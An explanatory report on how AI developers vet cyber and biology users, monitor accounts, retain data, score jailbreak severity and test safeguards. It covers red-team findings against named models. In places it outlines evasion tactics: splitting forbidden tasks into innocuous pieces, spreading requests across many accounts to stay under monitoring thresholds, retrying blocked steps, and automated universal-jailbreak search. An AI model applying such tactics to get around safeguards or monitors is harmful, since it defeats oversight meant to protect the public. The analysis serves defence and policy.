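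Anthropic first offered its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a program it started in April 2026 to secure critical software. About 40 organizations were getting access to Mythos Preview that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic focused on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, according to SecurityWeek. Mythos 5.1 went only to US organizations at first, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the US government.

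Most security professionals don't work for organizations like these. They could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but until October it had a single level of access and covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the three-tier version, which includes Mythos 5.1 and later models. Anthropic also moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier. Customers on any paid plan can apply. The program is for dual-use work on systems that a team has permission to protect, so approval doesn't entitle anyone to assistance with ransomware.

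### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

OpenAI gave far more people access from the start. In April 2026, it planned to expand Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was working with about 40 organizations.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, verify their identity and protect their account with a phishing-resistant login method. Organizations apply for their teams. OpenAI considers what the applicant wants to do, how risky it is, and whether the applicant can improve cybersecurity more widely. Approved users get fewer refusals when they analyze malware, confirm that a flaw is real or check that a patch works, but they may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI still blocks them from using its models to steal credentials, evade detection, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

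In August 2026 OpenAI divided this access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research and security testing. By late November, OpenAI offered the following:

| Model | Not approved | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
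| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but has no effect on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, so even a well-qualified independent researcher generally has to use OpenAI's best model with the same safeguards as everybody else. OpenAI has good reason to be more careful with a stronger model, but the rule favors people with an employer, and independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later fix.

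The looser safeguards are also off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app the user then has to switch them on for a request. This limits the damage if someone takes over the account of an employee who never needed them.

### How much each tier unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

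The first two figures differ by only half a point because Blue turns off the classifiers around Sol but doesn't change Sol itself, which OpenAI also trained to refuse this kind of work. If the model refuses 98% of the requests on its own, turning off the classifiers can unlock at most the other 2%. The difference could even be chance, since OpenAI doesn't report how many requests it used.

To remove the second barrier, OpenAI had to train another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built from Sol to refuse less and do better at some specialized tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers complained that it kept refusing them even after OpenAI had approved them. Anthropic can use one model for both Fable and Mythos only because that model complies with most requests once the classifiers are off.

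These figures measure willingness more than skill. On a benchmark for turning flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Sol also scored higher on finding flaws and writing them up, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports sometimes lacked detail. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better on two other tests. So Sol already has most of the skill, and Red largely adds a model that will use it when asked.

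Sol refuses 98% of advanced requests but still scores well on benchmarks, probably because a benchmark supplies a contained target, while OpenAI's example of a request Sol refuses is to test a live production system. Sol's refusals evidently depend a great deal on how someone presents the task.

The figures also don't show that Blue is useless, because the test leaves out the work it is meant for, such as investigating a break-in or reviewing code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from the leading models. It would be useful for them to know how many more of these everyday requests Blue answers, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that figure.

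### Vetting biologists through their institutions

Biologists can't show an owner's permission the way a security tester can, so the developers rely heavily on the institutions where biologists work.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research accepts only organizations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to act for the organization, and the research must fit the organization's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. The terms also call for channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse of the access.

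Members can get answers about potentially dangerous work that OpenAI blocks for the public. OpenAI still monitors members and blocks the highest-risk categories for them. OpenAI also has a specialized biology model, which has been open to eligible organizations worldwide since September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved scientists can use Mythos for the professional research that Fable's classifiers block, while Anthropic keeps its other safeguards in place, including those for cybersecurity. Anthropic worked with the US government to enroll the first participants around the launch of Mythos 5.1, and by December life scientists could apply.

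*Know Your Scientist*, a paper from February 2026, argues for this approach by comparing it with banking. Banks check who a new customer is and then watch the account for signs of money laundering. The paper argues that AI companies also need to do both. A company that only checks identities will miss a real scientist who gradually turns to misuse, and it can't trace suspicious activity to a person unless it knows who its users are. The paper proposes using universities and research institutes for the identity checks because they already vet their staff through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics reviews.

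This saves the developer from judging thousands of scientists itself. But it also means that scientists need an employer with a compliance office to get access, and a two-person start-up or a poorly funded university may not have one.

### Monitoring accounts over time

If a jailbreak hides 80% of an attacker's harmful requests from a classifier, most of them will get through when each request is judged separately. But the classifier still flags the other 20%, and the company can count these flags across the whole account. If it reviewed every account with at least five flags in 50 requests, it would review about 98% of such attackers. If the classifier also flagged 1% of harmless requests, the company would review only about one in 7,000 ordinary users.

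In rough outline, when an OpenAI account reaches a defined level of risk, automated systems examine it more closely, and in some cases a person does too. OpenAI uses a variety of signals and doesn't publish its thresholds. In cybersecurity, the systems and reviewers look for repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. In biology, they look for repeated requests for practical help that violates OpenAI's policy. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or suspend or ban it.

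The one-in-7,000 figure understates the risk for some people, because false alarms don't fall at random. Someone who tests networks for a living may set off the same classifier all day and look much like an attacker. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and will sometimes flag valuable defensive work, so it may respond to a suspicious account by inviting the user to apply for trusted access.

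An attacker can also spread requests across many accounts. Someone who splits 50 requests evenly among 25 accounts makes only two from each, so no account reaches five flags. To catch this, a company needs records of what the accounts did so that it can tell they belong together.

Many people use a model through another company's product, and that company may send all of its users' requests through one account. If one student using a homework app asks for malware, banning the app's OpenAI account would cut off the whole app. OpenAI lets its business customers attach a *safety identifier*, a label for each end user, so that it can restrict only the student. OpenAI doesn't describe the label as compulsory. If a customer leaves it out, OpenAI has to act against the whole account or find another way to tell the users apart.

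### Thirty days of records

Before Fable 5, many business customers had an agreement called *zero data retention*, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Banks and hospitals like these agreements because the developer can't leak or read data it hasn't kept, but this also means the developer can't look for patterns across a month of requests.

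With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic for 30 days, even when they use the models through another company's cloud. AWS, for example, blocks requests to these models from accounts set to retain no data. Anthropic says that it won't train models on the data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the exceptions as safety investigations and legal requirements.

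In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", particularly if competitors didn't follow. It still considered the records essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI didn't adopt such rules, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argued that they conflict with many organizations' security obligations and promises to the people they serve. OpenAI was selling a rival product, but the objection is serious. A hospital that has promised patients that no outside company will store their records can't keep that promise if Anthropic stores prompts containing them.

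However, OpenAI agreed that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its alternative, Private Safety Processing, keeps the text on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated monitors search the text for patterns. If they find something, OpenAI learns what kind of activity it was and how severe, but its staff can't read the conversation. The customer can read it and decide whether to share it, for instance to appeal a restriction.

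Two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. It stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. The Stack presented it as a solution for businesses that the June policy had deterred.

Both systems resolve most of the privacy objection, but they make alerts harder to investigate. An employee of the developer who reads a suspicious conversation can often tell a security test from a real attack, but this is much harder with only a category and a severity score. The customer can read the text, but that only helps if the customer is honest, competent and willing to investigate its own staff.

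Anthropic also relaxed its rule before the replacement was ready. From September, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention until they got the new system, and this option was still open in November. Classifiers still check each of these customers' requests, but Anthropic can't search their past conversations for slow or divided attacks, which was its main reason for keeping records. The exception suggests that Anthropic found the rule's commercial cost high enough to accept some of the risk for a while.

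### How identity checks fail

Verification establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. A thief may have stolen the login, or the owner may be selling access.

Stricter login requirements protect accounts against theft. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password isn't enough. To use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface, an approved organization also has to connect from approved network addresses. But neither measure stops an account holder from selling access, because they can sign in normally and pass along other people's requests. OpenAI's terms forbid this, and monitoring might detect it if the account's behavior changes.

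Ordinary accounts are much easier to get than verified ones. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts to collect huge numbers of answers, then train their own models on them. An attacker who can open accounts that easily loses little when Anthropic bans one. A verified user loses more from a ban, because they can't easily get a second identity. This is probably the strongest reason to verify users, even when the check is imperfect.

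An insider could pass verification without a fake identity. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. A person in that position today would have the affiliation and plausible research purpose that a biology program requires. OpenAI requires a named person to watch for insider threats, but the effectiveness of this safeguard depends on how well the institution carries it out.

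Intermediaries add another weak point because the developer doesn't vet their customers directly. Ordinary Daybreak members may not resell their access or build it into products for others. But under a separate partner program, OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco use the models in security products and in work for clients. This reaches far more defenders than OpenAI could vet itself, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to notice clients who misrepresent themselves.

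Access can also leak from a vetted group too small to need any of these routes. VKTR ran a headline that an unauthorized group had reportedly gained access to "Anthropic's most dangerous AI", presumably Mythos Preview, days after its launch. Even a list of a few dozen organizations includes thousands of employees and contractors.

### What monitoring has caught

The best-known public case predates these programs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers posed as a security company and divided the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in September. It investigated for about ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims.

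Monitoring let Anthropic find the operation, stop it and learn how it was done, but it didn't prevent the first break-ins. Each step could have passed for an ordinary security test, so a company needs to look at more than one request to detect an operation like this.

A case like this can't show what share of attackers the monitors find, because attackers they miss don't appear in any report. Counts of banned accounts wouldn't show it either, since a rising count could mean better detection, more attackers or stricter rules. OpenAI describes its enforcement process for GPT-5.6 in some detail but doesn't say how many accounts it has banned as a result.

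### Repairing a safeguard

Developers learn about new jailbreaks from their own monitoring, hired testers and members of the public, and some developers pay for reports. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it hadn't yet released. In a later bounty program for Fable 5, testers found none in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic has also provided a form for reporting universal jailbreaks. A criminal group might pay considerably more than $25,000 for a reliable way to misuse a leading model, so bounties probably work best on people who wouldn't have sold to criminals anyway.

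OpenAI describes the next steps as reproducing the jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. Reproducing it matters because a model's answers vary, and a reported success may have been luck or may have produced nothing harmful. The developer can then add the attack and variations on it to a classifier's training data, train the main model to refuse it, or change the rules on what to block. If the developer trains only on the exact wording in the report, a slightly reworded attack may still get through.

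OpenAI repaired its safeguards against a jailbreak that its own automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, the model still solved 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when the jailbreak was used with the safeguards on. After further changes, it solved none. That result applies only to that attack. When OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported, the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones.

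The second round of tests should include harmless requests, because the easiest way to stop a jailbreak is to block everything that resembles it. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report also blocked harmless requests.

Stored conversations are most useful during repair. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives researching and fixing jailbreaks as a reason for keeping data for 30 days. With those records, the company can check whether anyone used a newly reported jailbreak before the fix, see what they got from it, and ban them. When the text is on a customer's servers, the developer may have to run its monitors over it again or ask the customer to share it. If nobody kept the text, the developer can still block future use of the jailbreak but can't find out who used it earlier.

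## Kinds of bypass and how their severity is judged

How urgently a developer should repair a bypass depends on what failed and what an attacker could do as a result. Public claims often leave out both. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Both sides can be right in such a dispute, because a prompt may get past the model's own refusals while the classifiers still stop anything dangerous.

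### Which part failed

A jailbreak uses prompts to get help that the safeguards would block. People can also get that help by stealing an account or altering a copy of the model. This table sorts bypasses by which part of the system fails.

| Part that fails | What a tester would find | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | The model agrees to something it should decline | Train it further, and rely on the classifiers meanwhile |
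| The classifiers | A harmful request or answer gets a low score | Retrain the classifier without changing the model |
| Account checks | Someone gets looser safeguards with a false identity or another person's login | Close the account and tighten the checks |
| Configuration | A working safeguard is missing or wrongly connected in one product | Correct the settings or the software |
| Serving hardware | Tampering with the machines changes the model's answers | Secure or replace the machines |
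| The weights | Someone has a copy and can retrain it | Nothing, for copies that are already out |

Configuration errors are easy to mistake for jailbreaks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 16 kinds of harmful requests with the outer classifiers off. The model gave unsafe answers 5.3% of the time through the programming interface and 0.5% of the time on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions called a system prompt. So a business that connects to the model without such instructions gets a noticeably less cautious product, even though nobody has bypassed any safeguards.

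Attacks on hardware have received less attention than attacks through prompts. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN that attackers can hack the hardware that runs major models and make chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers. Such an attack can harm people who never tried to misuse the model, and a classifier that looks for forbidden subjects may not detect faulty answers on ordinary subjects.

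A national security agency could find any of these failures, and it may have more access than most outside testers, who test only what a customer can reach. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them. So if an agency reports that it "got around the safeguards", it matters whether it did so as an ordinary customer or with help that an attacker wouldn't have.

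A bypass can sometimes succeed without any part of the safeguards failing. When a testing company reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, Anthropic concluded that its rules allowed every request. In 10 of them, the testers had divided a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Retraining a classifier to enforce the same rules wouldn't stop this, so Anthropic would have to change the rules or monitor how the pieces fit together.

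### How much a bypass unlocks

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks by breadth. The mildest kind unlocks only requests within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and Anthropic usually rates this kind of jailbreak low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

A cinema's website might have a chatbot that is meant to keep film endings secret but is so cautious that it also refuses to say what time a film ends. A user who tricks it into giving the time has entered the safety margin, which is the set of harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. Getting it to reveal how one film ends is a narrow jailbreak, because the other endings stay protected.

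*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Cunningham and colleagues set a similar threshold for a serious bypass. FAR.AI's definition applies to each field separately, so a jailbreak can be universal for cyberattacks even if it doesn't work for biology.

### The four criteria

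Breadth is one of four criteria in a severity framework that Anthropic proposed on June 30, 2026. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. In July, Anthropic developed the proposal into a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

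| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | For how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
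| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about prompting language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. For example, a jailbroken model might produce 50 supposed flaws, of which only three are real, and the attacker would still need an expert to identify those three.

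The developer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The developer can raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is severe enough by itself; no fix is likely soon; and the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open problem.

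Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw when it became public in December 2021, before any other tool could, the gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects it, so the same behavior scores zero today.

### Two invented findings

Suppose a tester finds that a wording already popular on social media gets a model to point out common flaws in websites. It works the first time for most kinds of flaw, but free scanners find the same flaws. Suppose also that a government laboratory spends four months developing a method that gets the model to produce expert-quality attacks of almost every kind. The method takes skill to use, and the laboratory tells only the developer.

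The scores below are illustrative and assume that all four criteria run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| | Popular wording | Laboratory's method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 9 |
| Result | CJS-0, because there is no gain | A level based on the sum, which the developer may raise |

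Without the rule about zero gain, the harmless trick would outrank the dangerous method. The rule only partly solves this problem. If the popular wording found slightly more than the scanners did, its capability gain would be 1 and its total would be 12, so it would still outrank the laboratory's method.

Adding the scores can be defended if each point multiplies the risk, as the exponential levels suggest. A jailbreak that helps a great many people a little can then be as bad as one that helps a few people a lot. This is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but works poorly for catastrophes, because a thousand amateurs with slightly better scanners are still unlikely to bring down a power grid. The developer could use its discretion to raise the score of the laboratory's method, but not to lower the score of the popular wording. Scoring ease and discoverability over a smaller range than capability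 gain would reduce the problem.

The discoverability score of zero is also unreliable, because the laboratory can keep its own method secret but can't know whether somebody else has found it.

### Who uses the framework, and what critics say

In September, Anthropic used the criteria to report that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. It described such a jailbreak as easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that offers high uplift. This finding does not rule out serious jailbreaks that miss one of those conditions, such as the laboratory's method above. In late November, Anthropic still called the framework an early draft, and no other developer appears to have published ratings on the scale.

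One objection to scoring jailbreaks by severity comes from software security, which has long rated flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it, so the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same weakness, because the same technique can have very different consequences when used on a customer-service chatbot than on a model that controls a company's servers.

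I think this is a smaller problem when the concern is misuse by customers than when companies are protecting their own AI agents. Someone who wants help with an attack can usually choose the product, connect their own tools and ignore the customer-service chatbot. The omission of real-world exploitation is a bigger problem, although Anthropic's June proposal gave active attacks on power grids or banking systems as an example of the most severe class. Anthropic would begin deploying fixes for that class immediately.

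Another objection is that companies are grading their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers gain by understating severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Publishing the criteria helps outsiders dispute a score, but the developer still applies them, and the disagreement over the 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1 was about whether there was anything to score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and eventually having an outside clearinghouse grade all reports. Gleave has a professional interest in outside testing because he runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, but developers do have the conflict of interest he describes.

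They support the framework and want other developers to join it and extend it to chemical and biological weapons. Extending it would take more than changing the examples, because Anthropic compares a cyber jailbreak with scanners and other tools that testers can run themselves, but nobody can safely test whether a jailbroken answer helps make a chemical or biological weapon.

The choice of baseline also weakens developers' incentive to fix jailbreaks. The more that other companies' models help with dangerous tasks, the less an attacker gains from jailbreaking this one, so a careless competitor lowers everyone else's severity scores. The lower scores are a fair measure of what one attacker gains from one jailbreak, but they would be a poor reason for every developer to leave the same vulnerability unfixed.

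Other scales leave out the baseline. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak up to 10 points: 4 for the share of developers and models affected, 3 for working across different subjects and 3 for the danger of the output. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore gets 4 points whatever it unlocks. The score is useful for deciding how many companies to warn, but less useful for judging how much an attacker has gained. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, is developing a broader scale for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber considers that project the natural place for a common standard, though its writer is a founding member of the project.

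### Why breadth matters so much

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it worried most about universal jailbreaks because it expected someone making a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each needs one answer that the safeguards should block, and each request has an independent 20% chance of getting through. These figures are illustrative. An attacker who gets one try per step succeeds at all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about once in ten million attempts. With *n* tries per step, the probability is:

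(1 − 0.8ⁿ)¹⁰

| Tries per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 49% | About 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 | 67% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 32% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% |

The same safeguard can be nearly impenetrable or nearly useless depending on how often people can retry, which is why retry limits and account bans matter. If every blocked request had a 5% chance of ending the attempt for good, someone with otherwise unlimited tries would complete all ten steps only 16% of the time. An attacker who can open a new account and continue where they left off avoids most of that effect.

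With a universal jailbreak, an attacker's chances of success at each step are no longer independent. A second safeguard might also let through 20% of harmful requests on average, but because one attacker in five has a jailbreak that always works and the other four are always blocked. An attacker picked at random would then have a 20% chance of completing all ten steps, about two million times the chance with one independent try per step. Both safeguards would have a recall of 80%, so outsiders couldn't tell them apart if the developer published only that figure.

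Real jailbreaks fall between these extremes. If its failures were random, a jailbreak that worked 75% of the time, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, would get an attacker through all ten steps of a task 6% of the time with one try per step, and 85% of the time with up to three. If it always failed on the same quarter of requests, retrying wouldn't help, and the attacker would need another source for those steps.

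The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs the model at every step. An expert who is stuck on only one step needs only a narrow jailbreak that covers it. In cybersecurity, a single unknown flaw in popular software can be valuable even if it was found with a narrow jailbreak, so the severity framework lets developers raise the score in such cases. Breadth matters most when an attacker needs many kinds of help and can't get them elsewhere.

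### Can the safeguards be disabled?

Strictly speaking, the safeguards can always be bypassed. A 2025 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. But the proof doesn't show how long it takes to find a prompt that works, or what the attacker gets from it. Saying only that safeguards can be bypassed doesn't distinguish a bypass that takes a specialist team a year from one that takes a teenager an afternoon.

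A useful account of a bypass has to state how much effort it took, how wide a range of requests it worked on, and how capable the model remained. For example, a government would learn much more from "three specialists worked for six weeks, got past the classifiers on a third of cyberattack requests, and the model then solved half as many tasks as usual" than from a bare statement that the model had been jailbroken.

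A measure of effort has to count both finding a bypass and using it, because a jailbreak might take 500 hours to discover and one minute to copy. FAR.AI estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which allows models to be compared. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that a model isn't proven safe if the toolkit finds none, and that a skilled attacker can probably do better than the toolkit.

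A long, confident answer looks like a success, so it is easy to overlook how capable the model still is after a bypass. *JADES* (2025) describes a system that checks the answer's content. It divides the original question into smaller ones, matches sentences from the answer to each, scores each match from 0 to 1, and combines the scores, weighted by each part's importance. The paper also reports that jailbroken answers can contain subtle errors. The combined score can still be too high when every part is essential. For example, a cake recipe with the right ingredients but an oven temperature that would burn the cake might score 0.7.

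Some bypasses reduce a model's capability much more than others. In the tests described earlier, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions by more than half, while another left GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity skills almost intact. An attacker whose bypass halves a leading model's ability may be better off with an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

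## What testers have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing leading AI models in November 2023 and has since studied more than 30. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, shows that the best-protected models were becoming much harder to jailbreak. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

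The ratio doesn't show how hard the later model was to jailbreak in absolute terms. The later jailbreak would have taken less than seven hours if the earlier one had taken 10 minutes, but most of a year if the earlier one had taken a week.

AISI also found that the strength of safeguards varied between models. Developers build their strongest safeguards for a few fields, so a model's safeguards can be hard to get around for help with a biological weapon but easy to get around in another field. A good result for one company's biology safeguards is therefore weak evidence about its cybersecurity safeguards, and even weaker evidence about another company's model.

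In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This makes the 40-fold increase in effort somewhat less reassuring. Few attackers can hire 40 times as much skilled labor, but a program may be able to do much of the work for the cost of computing time.

### Six hours for GPT-5.5

AISI's experts then attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from April 2026, and found a universal jailbreak after six hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak made the model produce prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks that took many steps.

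This jailbreak worked across many steps, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a new one at each step. That weakens the protection OpenAI expects from the length of a serious cyberattack.

The number of queries answered doesn't measure how much of its skill the model retained during the attack. OpenAI later changed its safeguards, but AISI did not verify that the final version stopped the attack.

### Thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5

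Testers spent far longer on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports that its staff, the US government, AISI and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch on June 9, 2026. In the system card, Anthropic judged that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

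On June 30, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. It added that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's center for testing AI, had examined both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

If testers spend 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none, that suggests finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. This is a rough estimate that assumes the same small chance of success in each hour. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the testers would have had a 95% probability of finding at least one. One person working full time would need about six months to put in 1,000 hours, but a team of ten would need only two and a half weeks.

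Anthropic's total adds together the hours of very different groups, and a specialist with a good idea may achieve more in an afternoon than a beginner does in months. The result is good evidence that a casual attacker could not find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but much weaker evidence that a well-funded team could not find one by working for a year.

Testers and members of the public reported lesser bypasses, including the one by Amazon's researchers. At the end of June, Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in its mildest category. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its comparison with weaker models supports that rating in the Amazon case.

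Anthropic's September statement doesn't extend this record, because it rules out only critical jailbreaks, a smaller class than universal ones. That is no reason to think anyone has found a universal jailbreak since June.

### GPT-5.6 and testers with a privileged view

OpenAI used outside testers and an automated search to test the safeguards on GPT-5.6, which it released on July 9, 2026. Four private organizations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on June 3, looking for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI fixed weaknesses as the organizations reported them, and states that it had addressed all of their findings by launch.

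AISI tested the model separately over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws or developed exploits. The model also appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. Between rounds, OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak.

AISI had also helped test Fable 5, and no tester reported a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were stronger than GPT-5.6's, but the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its thousands of hours of testing were AISI's. Fable 5 also blocked more ordinary security work than GPT-5.6 did, and a developer that blocks more can usually make its safeguards harder to get past.

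The testers of GPT-5.6 also had information that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let them see live classifier decisions and the safety reasoner's reasoning, and it gave AISI the exact wording of the policy.

Such feedback can make a search much shorter. Opening a four-digit combination lock can take up to 10,000 tries, but it takes at most 40 if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right. AISI's "hours" therefore probably understate how long an outsider would need to find the same jailbreak, perhaps by a lot. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving some equally skilled testers only what an ordinary customer sees.

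Access to the classifiers' decisions matters much less for using a jailbreak that has already been found. If a tester's jailbreak leaked before OpenAI fixed it, an attacker could copy it without that access. The testers' access therefore biases the estimate of how hard jailbreaks are to discover, but it doesn't make the ones AISI found any less dangerous.

Testers' experience adds to the same bias. Many of the private organizations' staff had tested earlier OpenAI models and knew the company's policies and safeguards, so they could do more in an hour than a newcomer could. But real attackers can keep trying for months after the launch, may number in the thousands, and can share what works.

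### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. These are hours on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, so the search was equivalent to running 1,000 of those chips for about a month. If a chip cost $1.50 an hour to rent, the search would cost roughly $1 million, which a state could easily afford, as could some criminal groups.

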